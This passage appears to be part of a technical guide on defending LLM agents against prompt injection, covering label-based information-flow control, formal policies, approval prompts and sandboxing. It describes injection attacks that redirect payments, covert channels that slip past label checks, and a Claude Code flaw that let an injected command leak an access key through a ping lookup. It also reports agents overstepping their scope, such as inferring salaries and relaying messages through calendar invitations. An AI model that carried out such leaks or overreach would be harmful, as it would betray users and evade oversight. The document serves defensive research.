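Tallam and Miller also criticise the default policy for treating all untrusted data as equally dangerous. They propose allowing low-risk reads after a basic check, asking the user to confirm changes to their own files, and keeping full checks for emails and payments. They object to Python because its exceptions and dynamic types make programs hard to analyse, and recommend a small purpose-built language with a machine-checked proof.

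### How labels combine and spread

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. The central rule is that an output's label is the join of its inputs' labels, meaning the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. If *c* is computed from *a* and *b*, then label(*c*) = label(*a*) ⊔ label(*b*).

For trust labels, the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. A secrecy label can be the set of people allowed to read a value, and the join of two such labels is the intersection of their sets. If the company and merchant A may read one price list, and the company and merchant B may read another, then only the company may read anything computed from both.

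This works well for ordinary code. A program that adds two numbers and ignores a third produces a sum that carries only the labels of the two numbers it added. A model's output, however, may depend on anything in its input, so the orchestrator has to give the output the labels of everything the model has read. After the invoice assistant's model has read one email, every action it proposes is untrusted. Once it has read mail from two suppliers, it can't safely write to either of them, and as it reads more mail, the accumulated labels soon block every useful action.

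In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft added labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent that keeps everything in one conversation. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on its Slack tasks.

One remedy is to identify which inputs influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the influential messages and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the answer can carry a less restrictive label. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still treats the general problem of separating flows inside a model as open. It also puts the labels and the code that propagates them in the TCB, so a reviewer has to read that code too.

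The other remedy is to relax a label deliberately. Declassification makes a secret value less secret. For example, the company declassifies its total spending on paper when it tells its auditors that figure, which is derived from every supplier's prices. Endorsement makes an untrusted value trusted. The invoice policy in effect endorses an amount from an email once ordinary code has confirmed that it is within the open order. Each relaxation is an exception to the guarantee, so a reviewer needs to find them all and ask what an attacker could do with each.

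### FIDES

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to keep labels from spreading without hiding more than necessary. Its planning model works step by step, as in an ordinary agent, and code inspects each tool result before the model sees it. If adding part of the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the code stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For an emailed invoice, the model could see an authenticated sender address and the date, with a variable's name in place of the message.

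When the planner needs information from the message, it can query a quarantined model for an answer of a limited type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it even though it comes from an untrusted email. This is far safer than giving the planner free text, but the limit applies to each answer, so a hundred yes-or-no answers can carry up to a hundred bits.

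Before each consequential call, FIDES can check that the decision to make the call rests on trusted information and that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. The first check can be relaxed for some arguments. For example, a message tool might require a trusted recipient but accept message text from an untrusted web page.

| Tasks completed without attack, GPT-4o (%) | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
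|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with the same kind of checks, and 16 more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. It completed fewer travel tasks than that agent. The travel policy lets many tools run after an untrusted read, so hiding data did not help, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

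Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 times against FIDES with its checks off, and never against FIDES with them on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes in the last case, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after reading the records. Across the designs they tested, they excluded successes counted by AgentDojo in which the policy had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the attack only altered text. Those exclusions are reasonable for a test of the policy, but a company might care about altered text.

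The test also favoured the labels somewhat. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every route the attackers would take, but an engineer labelling a real mailbox doesn't have a list of those routes. The tests did not include the limited answer types, because few tasks needed them.

### What noninterference requires

Labels are a mechanism, and a reviewer also needs a statement of what they should achieve. The classic one is noninterference. Let *x* and *y* be two complete sets of inputs to a deterministic system *S*, and write *x* ≈ *y* if they agree on everything a given observer may see. The system satisfies noninterference for that observer if

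for all *x* and *y*, *x* ≈ *y* implies *S*(*x*) ≈ *S*(*y*).

If the observer is merchant A and the inputs differ only in merchant B's prices, A must receive exactly the same emails in both cases. The same formula covers trust if *x* and *y* differ only in untrusted data and the observer sees only the outputs that must not depend on that data.

FIDES is designed to enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full noninterference. Explicit secrecy forbids copying secrets into public outputs but does not limit what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would in practice stop an agent from using any publicly visible tool after reading a secret.

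Dongol shows that a check that tracks only data flow can miss a leak. In the example, a plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Every call passes the check because both numbers are public constants. But an injected email can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the number then reveals one bit of them. Dongol models CaMeL's normal mode, and CaMeL's STRICT mode is meant to close this channel.

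Tracking conditions is difficult to get right, however. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's interpreter that resembles one published in the 1970s. Adapted to the invoices, the plan goes like this:

1. Set two flags, A and B, to true.
2. If merchant B's secret price is above €40, set flag A to false.
3. If flag A is true, set flag B to false.
4. If flag B is true, send merchant A an email.

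If the price is high, the interpreter marks flag A as secret and skips the assignment in the third step. Flag B stays true and public, so the email goes out. If the price is low, the second step does nothing, so flag A stays public. Flag B then becomes false, and no email goes out. Merchant A learns whether the price is above €40 because the email depends only on flag B, which the interpreter still treats as public.

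Another leak was outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that CaMeL used to run it and retry after a failure. The loop didn't track labels, and whether the policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues also found that untrusted values became trusted when they were inserted into a string. A reviewer should look for faults like these in any label-tracking orchestrator, starting with the code that surrounds the tracked part.

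### A machine-checked interpreter

Garby and colleagues propose the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. It has operations for sending a prompt, receiving a response, copying a conversation temporarily and clearing it. Every value and conversation carries a label. The current point in the program also has a label, which records the conditions that led there. A developer can write the two-model pattern in this language, so it doesn't have to be part of the architecture.

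They defined the language and proved its properties in Lean, a system that checks each step of a proof by computer. The main theorem establishes a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The usual definition of noninterference needs two changes to apply here.

A model samples its responses, so the same input can lead to different results. The theorem therefore compares probability distributions over what the observer sees. It is also termination-insensitive, which means it allows a secret to influence whether a run finishes. A run may never produce a result because it loops forever or because a check stops it.

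Let *μ* and *ν* be the two distributions over visible results *r*, for inputs that differ only in ways the observer may not see. Each may add up to less than 1, with the shortfall being the chance of no result. The theorem guarantees a single distribution *ω* that covers both:

*μ*(*r*) ≤ *ω*(*r*) and *ν*(*r*) ≤ *ω*(*r*) for every *r*, with Σ *ω*(*r*) ≤ 1.

Suppose the assistant accepts a merchant's offer 60% of the time, refuses it 30% of the time and stops without finishing 10% of the time. With a different secret price, the figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. The definition allows this difference because a distribution *ω* with 60% acceptances and 40% refusals covers both cases. If the assistant always finished, and accepted 60% of the time in one case and 50% in the other, *ω* would need 60% acceptances and 50% refusals, which add up to more than 100%. For programs that always finish, the two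 distributions must therefore be identical. In general, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing.

The proof constructs *ω* using an imaginary version of the interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see, and returns a dummy value instead. This version is at least as likely as the real one to produce each visible result. It also behaves the same for both inputs, because it never uses the part in which they differ.

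A developer can write `endorse` to make an untrusted value trusted. A further theorem guarantees that this can't be used to release a secret. A reviewer can find every such exception by searching for `endorse`.

Garby and colleagues also proved that the interpreter which calls the model matches the mathematical definition, so the guarantee applies to the program that runs and not just to a description of it. But several things lie outside the proof:

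- The developer has to label each data source correctly and put checks in front of each sensitive tool.
- The calculus models tools and data sources as part of the program, so the proof doesn't cover a real bank or mail server.
- The match between the interpreter and its definition assumes that the model draws each response independently from a fixed distribution, given the conversation.
- Lean treats the network call to the model as an unknown function, and a reviewer has to trust or inspect the code behind it.
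- The theorem covers one complete run. An outside program that restarts the agent and watches whether it stops could accumulate small leaks.

The researchers built an agent called Randori in the language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first runs its plan on made-up data, so it can retry after a failure there without revealing anything real. With checks always on, it completed 36 of 48 task runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

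Much of Randori's advantage may come from letting its privileged model write endorsements into the plan, which CaMeL does not allow. The model writes them before it has seen any untrusted data. Without endorsements, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. But if a model decides which untrusted values to trust, that model is in the TCB for any claim that relies on trust labels. The company could write its own endorsements for the invoice assistant and forbid the model from adding more.

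### What a monitor can't see in one run

The payment rule and the leakage rule differ in a way that better engineering can't remove. A violation of "pay only registered accounts" is visible in a single run, when the assistant requests the payment, which makes the rule what computer scientists call a safety property. Basin (2012) restates Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a system's actions and stop the system.

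Noninterference compares runs, so it isn't a safety property. If the assistant sends merchant A a polite refusal, the monitor sees one email. Whether that email leaks merchant B's prices depends on what the assistant would have sent if the prices had been different, and that run never happened. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give a similar example of a policy that monitoring can't enforce, namely that one value is not correlated with another. Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the term "hyperproperties" for properties of sets of runs.

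LLMbda's interpreter also monitors one run at a time, but its theorem holds because it enforces a stricter rule. Suppose a plan checks merchant B's price and then sends merchant A the same thank-you note whatever the result. The note leaks nothing, but a check at the mail tool has to block it. The interpreter observes only the branch that runs, so it can't distinguish this plan from one that sends a note in only one case, which would leak the result. A monitor that observes a single run therefore can't block every leak without also blocking some harmless actions.

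A checker that reads the whole plan before the plan runs can examine both branches. Garby and colleagues describe two such systems. TypeGuard, by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, type-checks an agent's generated programs in Haskell, and Odersky and colleagues use Scala's type system to keep secret data away from network calls. These checkers also have to refuse some harmless programs, and agents still complete fewer tasks under strict policies. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

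### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference also forbids things that users want. Dongol's example is an assistant that emails the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. The email reveals information from a private calendar, so sending it violates noninterference. The invoice assistant has the same problem with untrusted input. It is supposed to make payments in response to untrusted emails, so its payments can't be independent of them.

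Dongol proposes a different standard, relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use injections to tell two values of a secret apart, some input to the reference agent would also have let the attacker tell them apart. Tricking the calendar assistant into adding a password reset code therefore counts as a leak, but tricking it into sending the user's availability doesn't, because a genuine request would have obtained the availability too.

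Using this definition, Dongol analysed 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Lean. The results give a reviewer some specific faults to look for in an orchestrator:

- **Revoking tools too late.** An agent that loses its send tool after reading an untrusted email may already have used it. Taking away every tool an injection could call, at the moment of the first untrusted read, prevents such leaks for any plan, provided each injection is a single call and the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secrets.
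- **Budgets that an attacker can spend.** A limit of one email per run doesn't determine which email goes out. An injected call can send the reset code first, and the monitor then blocks the legitimate reply.
- **Approval of a tool instead of a call.** If a user's approval permits the next email whatever its contents, an injected email can use it up. The user should approve the exact recipient and text.
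- **Refusals that reveal something.** If an attacker can see the arguments of a refused call, the refusal itself can leak them.

Revoking tools is a problem for the invoice assistant, which has to send replies after reading mail. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. Even an agent that can do nothing meets this standard, so a reviewer has to check usefulness separately.

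The standard can also let an injection leak more than the reference agent does. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether one guess at a secret number is correct. An injection that reveals the whole number still passes, because for any two numbers, some guess would distinguish them. Dongol's results cover only leaks, so the company still needs its account check for injections that redirect a payment without revealing anything.

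### What an attacker can still choose

Even a perfect interpreter leaves the attacker some influence, because permitted values still come from untrusted text. If the paper merchant's open order is worth €5,000, a forged email can turn an invoice for €4,200 into one for €5,000, and every check passes. The money goes to the real merchant, which limits the damage, but the company has overpaid. Tighter rules, such as matching the amount to the goods delivered, would help if the company has a trusted record of deliveries.

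An attacker can do more when the quarantined model returns free text. Costa and colleagues note that an email can instruct the model to return an empty summary, which the agent will then deliver while following all the correct steps. A policy could require trusted content as well, but then the assistant couldn't summarise emails from outside.

Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers found the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the threats CaMeL addresses. Labels record where an instruction came from, but the user had asked the agent to follow whatever instructions were in that file.

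Some tasks also don't fit a plan written in advance. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests, nobody can know the steps before reading the email. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on the data. It did in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks.

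Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that accepts limits on what agents can do in exchange for security. The paper's patterns constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

FIDES offers a compromise, in which the quarantined model reads the email and picks from a short list of tasks. For the invoice assistant, these might be paying an invoice, acknowledging a question or forwarding the message to a person. An attacker who writes the email can choose the task, so the company should include only tasks it would be willing to run on any email.

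## Checking the policy that the orchestrator enforces

An interpreter with no bugs will still enforce a flawed rule, so after reading the code a reviewer also has to read the rules and work out what they permit. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that vets agents' tools with logic rules, acknowledges that a wrong rule or a missing exception can produce a wrong decision.

### Three rules for the invoice assistant

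The company might start with these:

```
1. Allow make_payment(account, amount, reference) only if
   some supplier s has register[s].account = account
   and amount ≤ register[s].open_order

2. Forbid make_payment(account, amount, reference) if
   the payment log already contains (account, reference)

3. Allow send_reply(recipient, text) only if
   some supplier s has register[s].address = recipient
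   and s is a permitted reader of text
```

Here `open_order` is the amount still unpaid on the supplier's order, and the permitted readers come from the labels that the orchestrator attaches to text.

| Harm | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| A forged email gives a new bank account for the merchant | 1 |
| The assistant processes the same invoice twice | 2 |
| A reply quotes a competitor's prices | 3 |
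| The merchant resends a paid invoice under a new number | None, if the order has enough left on it |
| The assistant pays the wrong registered supplier | None, if that supplier has a large enough open order |
| A clerk has entered a fraudster's account in the register | None |
| A payment reference quotes a competitor's prices | None |
| A reply promises the merchant a price rise | None |

The company intended the assistant to pay only the supplier who sent the invoice, but rule 1 allows payments to any supplier in the register. A reviewer who knows what the company intended can easily overlook the difference.

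*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports this kind of gap in practice. Its rule for AgentDojo's banking tasks allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. The rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, it allowed a payment that the attacker had asked for because the recipient appeared in the account's history. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250. Most of that was four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question.

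A rule also depends on the records used to apply it. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could become a permitted recipient by sending the victim an unsolicited payment, which would add the attacker to the payment history. Their benchmark could not test this.

### From a wish to a rule on tool calls

People state what they want in terms such as "fraud" and "confidential", while a monitor works with a tool's name and arguments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap. Conventional systems narrow it with layers. For example, an operating system controls which files a browser may open, and the browser, which can tell websites apart, controls which site receives which cookie. An agent turns a sentence directly into a tool call, so there is no intermediate layer where a rule about suppliers or secrets would naturally fit.

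The paper's example is a flaw in Claude Code. The developers wanted to keep secrets from strangers, but the policy they wrote was a list of commands. Claude Code asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Before contacting a computer, `ping` looks up the computer's name, and an injected instruction could make Claude Code put a stolen access key into that name. The lookup would then send the key to the attacker's server.

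Another rule in Yu and colleagues' tests was meant to block any change the user hadn't requested, but its code mostly checked the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay". In one travel task, it allowed an attacker's calendar entry because the user had asked the agent to send an email. In another, it blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not on its list of verbs.

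### When a policy matches its source

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the standard for a correct translation. Let *N* be the natural-language source and *P* the formal policy. They must agree on every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

*N* permits *a* in *s* if and only if *P* permits *a* in *s*.

The agent can do harm if *P* permits something that *N* forbids, and it can't do its job if *P* forbids something that *N* permits.

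Nobody can check this directly, because *N* doesn't give a definite answer in every case. Someone has to interpret it, and if a model does so, the check is itself probabilistic. Yu and colleagues had a rule-based checker and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 tool calls against the same written clauses, in a sample chosen to include many violations. The two agreed on only 51.6%, about what chance would produce. Of the 77 disagreements, the model got facts in the record wrong in 30, and the wording supported both readings in 43. For instance, the policy required a user's "yes" before any change, but didn't make clear whether one "yes" could cover several changes announced together.

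The paper divides the remaining work into three open problems. Grounding means specifying what the words refer to. For example, "Pay our suppliers" has no testable meaning until the company decides whether a supplier whose contract ended last week still counts. Checkability is the question of whether restricting the language of *N* and *P* could make comparing them reliable enough to be useful. Synthesis is the problem of building a translator that has a known limit on how far its output can diverge from the source and that can keep up as the user's instructions change during a task.

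### Progent

Writing rules by hand is slow, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes an unattractive choice between unreliable natural-language policies and formal languages that users can't work with. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write the rules for each task. A rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as allowing a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary code checks each call, applies the "forbid" rules first, and refuses anything that no rule allows. The policy develops as follows:

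1. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. It doesn't see the tool's result at this stage.
3. If an update may be necessary, a model drafts one using all the available information, including the result.
4. A solver, which is a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.
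5. If no such call exists, the update takes effect. Otherwise it needs approval.

An automatic update from policy *P* to *P*′ must satisfy *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. An attacker who fools the model in step 3 can make it propose a wider policy, but that policy can't take effect unnoticed.

With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The tests automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

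The solver compares each policy with the previous one but doesn't check either against what the user wanted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier version, whose guarantees depended on people writing correct and complete policies. Yu and colleagues reran Progent on the banking tasks with a small open-weight model, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks involved two user requests, one to pay the bill in a particular file and the other to pay a bill "like last month". Neither request names an account, so a policy derived from the request can't specify one. This is an example of the grounding problem, though Yu and colleagues developed a competing system.

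The company can add fixed rules, which Progent applies before the model's. Progent's algorithm passes any call that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid to the model-written policy, so it doesn't guarantee what Shi and colleagues state, that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed one. If the company's only rule is "allow payments to registered accounts", the model's policy decides whether to allow a payment to any other account. The company has to write "forbid payments to accounts outside the register" to keep the model out of the trusted computing base.

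### NOMOS

Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, derives its rules once from a written policy instead of from each request. A model reads each clause and selects a condition from a fixed list, along with the tools it applies to. The model does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work at all.

The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 7 of 53 for a retailer's. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

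With the repaired rules, the share of database changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. More than half of the retailer's remaining violations fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. The results on AgentDojo show what the rules cost:

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks, without and with NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with NOMOS |
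|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they revised the banking policy after seeing it obstruct ordinary tasks. They have not released the system's code.

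These checks show that a rule can function, but not that it has the right meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The invoice company could likewise replay last quarter's payments through its rules. That would reveal rules that refuse too much, but probably not rules that allow too much, since an ordinary quarter contains few frauds.

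Model-written rules often allow too much. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a model translate 372 written access rules into code. A single prompt produced code that passed all their tests for 15.3% of the rules, and a pipeline with intermediate checks raised this to 50.3%. One recurring error turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, just as rule 1 turned the invoice's sender into any supplier, and code with this kind of error still compiles.

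A translator can also produce rules that are too strict but still score well. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, generated rules from an 88-rule policy for medical records and replayed recorded runs through them. The rules would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues present this high rate as evidence that the rules cover more of the policy than earlier hand-written ones. But a policy that forbade all writing would have scored even higher, and they did not measure how much useful work remained possible. A live agent might have adapted after a refusal, for instance by asking for the confirmation that the policy required.

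### Why explicit rules are still worth having

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives three reasons to prefer an explicit policy to a model's judgement, even though the policy may be wrong.

People can explain NOMOS's decisions. When it refuses a call, its error message identifies the rule it applied and the sentence of the written policy that the rule is based on, so an accountant who disagrees knows which sentence to dispute.

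People can also analyse the policy without running the agent. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts and revises the policy, but a revision takes effect only after a solver confirms that it preserves a fixed set of security properties. The company could use a solver to check whether its rules allow any payment that exceeds an open order.

Finally, people can tighten it without losing what it already excluded. Retraining a model to resist a new trick might weaken its resistance to an old one. But if the company lowers a payment limit from €10,000 to €5,000, every payment that the old limit blocked stays blocked. This holds only under certain conditions:

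- The change really narrows the set of permitted actions. Adding an "allow" rule or an exception to a "forbid" rule makes a policy longer but more permissive.
- The terms keep their meaning. When a clerk adds a supplier to the register, rule 1 permits new payments although nobody has edited it.
- The enforcement stays correct and unchanged. A new payment tool that bypasses the check undoes the exclusion.

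### Harms that break no rule

Anthropic told NIST about an agent that had no access to the human resources system but worked out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It was allowed to read every document it used. Another agent had no access to email, so it used the calendar access the user had given it to pass on a message in the description of a one-on-one invitation. Anthropic argues that existing frameworks have no category for such cases, since NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on someone acting "without lawful authority". Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

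Finer rules could catch some of this. The company could treat any text that another person will read as an outgoing message, including calendar descriptions. This would stop the agent from relaying messages through invitations, but any agenda it added to a meeting would also have to pass the same checks as an email. Salaries are harder to protect. A ban on opening offer letters would prevent that inference, but it would also stop the agent from helping a manager prepare an offer. The agent might still estimate the same salaries from other documents, and nobody can list in advance every combination of documents that would reveal them.

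Yu and colleagues measured the effects of one such refinement. Under an earlier set of Slack rules, 15 of 105 attacks still succeeded, because one rule checked an argument that some of the tools didn't have. Replacing it with a broader rule, which required the user to have named the target, stopped all 15 but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. People often ask an agent on Slack to summarise an article that a colleague has posted, for example, and the agent then has to follow a link that it found in a message. An attacker wants the agent to do the same, so the rule blocks both.

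The invoice assistant also has a hidden channel in the payment reference, which the supplier will read. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one attack tried to smuggle out data in the subject line of a $0 transfer, and the monitor blocked it only because the recipient was unknown. A merchant in the register is a known recipient, so that check would not stop a payment reference from revealing a competitor's prices. The company can easily close this gap by requiring the reference to be the order number in its own records. Finer rules like this are easy to add when a trusted record determines the correct value, but much harder when the agent has to find that value by reading.

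### Asking a person

Some legitimate payments, such as the first one to a new supplier, will break any sensible set of rules. The usual remedy is to let a person approve exceptions, as Claude Code does with its permission prompts. Users approved about 93% of these prompts. The number of prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox in which the agent can work largely without asking.

Neither figure measures attention. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of requests, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. A 93% approval rate could therefore come from careful users whose agents mostly make reasonable requests, so the rate alone can't establish the decline in attention that Anthropic reports. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have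 been supervising it differently. The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts. A user who once saw a hundred prompts now sees sixteen, but may not read those sixteen more carefully.

An experiment with known right answers is more informative. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55.0% of the harmful ones. If harmful requests are rare, people like these would have an overall approval rate close to Claude Code's while approving more than half of the harmful requests.

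Other volunteers saw the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a summary of its consequences linked to the evidence. They approved 24.2% of the harmful requests and 85.8% of the harmless ones, and took about twice as long. A plain log of the same facts brought approvals of harmful requests down to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the extra information, not the summary. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the results don't show how people would respond after months of prompts.

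Reports from the field suggest that fatigue and unclear prompts both weaken user approval. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

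Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily improve the decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. Some approved each action, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower among the people who set them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

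For the invoice assistant, a button that lets an accountant approve a payment to an unregistered account would weaken the company's main claim. The claim would become "no payment goes to an account outside the register unless an accountant clicked Approve", and a fake invoice that fools the model may well fool a busy accountant too. The company could instead add the account to the register before paying. An employee would phone the supplier on a number the company already has, or finds independently if the supplier is new, and a second employee would confirm the new entry. The assistant would then resubmit the payment under rule 1, without needing an exception.

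## Reviewing the execution environment

The payment rule works only if the execution environment confines the agent's code. So after checking the rules, the reviewer has to examine that environment, starting with what separates it from the company's other systems.

### Three kinds of isolation

A program can calculate on its own, but to open a file, send data or start another program, it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. The common ways of confining an agent's code differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

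A process sandbox runs code on the computer's ordinary kernel and restricts which requests the code can make to it. Anthropic added one to Claude Code, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Code inside it can read files, can write only in the project folder, and has no network access by default. A process sandbox starts quickly, but the agent still shares a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in any system call the sandbox allows may give the agent control of the whole machine. The sandbox's filters also have to fit the program, because a filter loose enough for any program exposes most of the kernel. This is a problem for coding agents, which may run any program.

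gVisor, an open-source isolation system for containers, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux and answers the confined code's system calls itself. If the code asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never receives the request. Some requests do lead gVisor to call the host, but only in a limited set of ways. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai chats.

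A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, running on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. It needs more memory than a container and has to boot. MicroVMs use less memory and boot faster because they leave out most of the virtual hardware. In August 2026 Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, engineers at Microsoft, explained why they had adopted microVMs for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent's orchestrator, tools, credentials and model-written code had all shared one machine. The orchestrator now runs separately, and each agent's tools and code run in a microVM. Microsoft rejected ordinary containers because they share the host's kernel.

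| | Process sandbox | gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers the code | The host's | gVisor's own | The virtual machine's own |
| What the code still shares with the host | The whole kernel, minus filtered calls | A small part of the kernel, through gVisor | The hypervisor and the code behind the virtual devices |
| What full rights inside usually give the agent | The host, since the same kernel enforces the sandbox | Control of the sandbox's simulated resources | Control of the inner kernel and everything it enforces |

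All three share the processor, so none reliably stops attacks that infer another program's data from the processor's behaviour. The ranking is also not fixed. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer, since the code behind a virtual device can be more complex than a system call. gVisor's developers have a stake in that comparison, but a reviewer still needs to know which devices a virtual machine has.

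### Controls that survive full rights inside

A reviewer should assume that the agent will obtain root, the administrator account on Linux. In a virtual machine, root can remove any control that the virtual machine's own kernel enforces, such as separate user accounts or a firewall. Controls in the hypervisor, on the host or elsewhere on the network stay in place. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms around Claude Cowork's virtual machine would still work if the agent obtained root.

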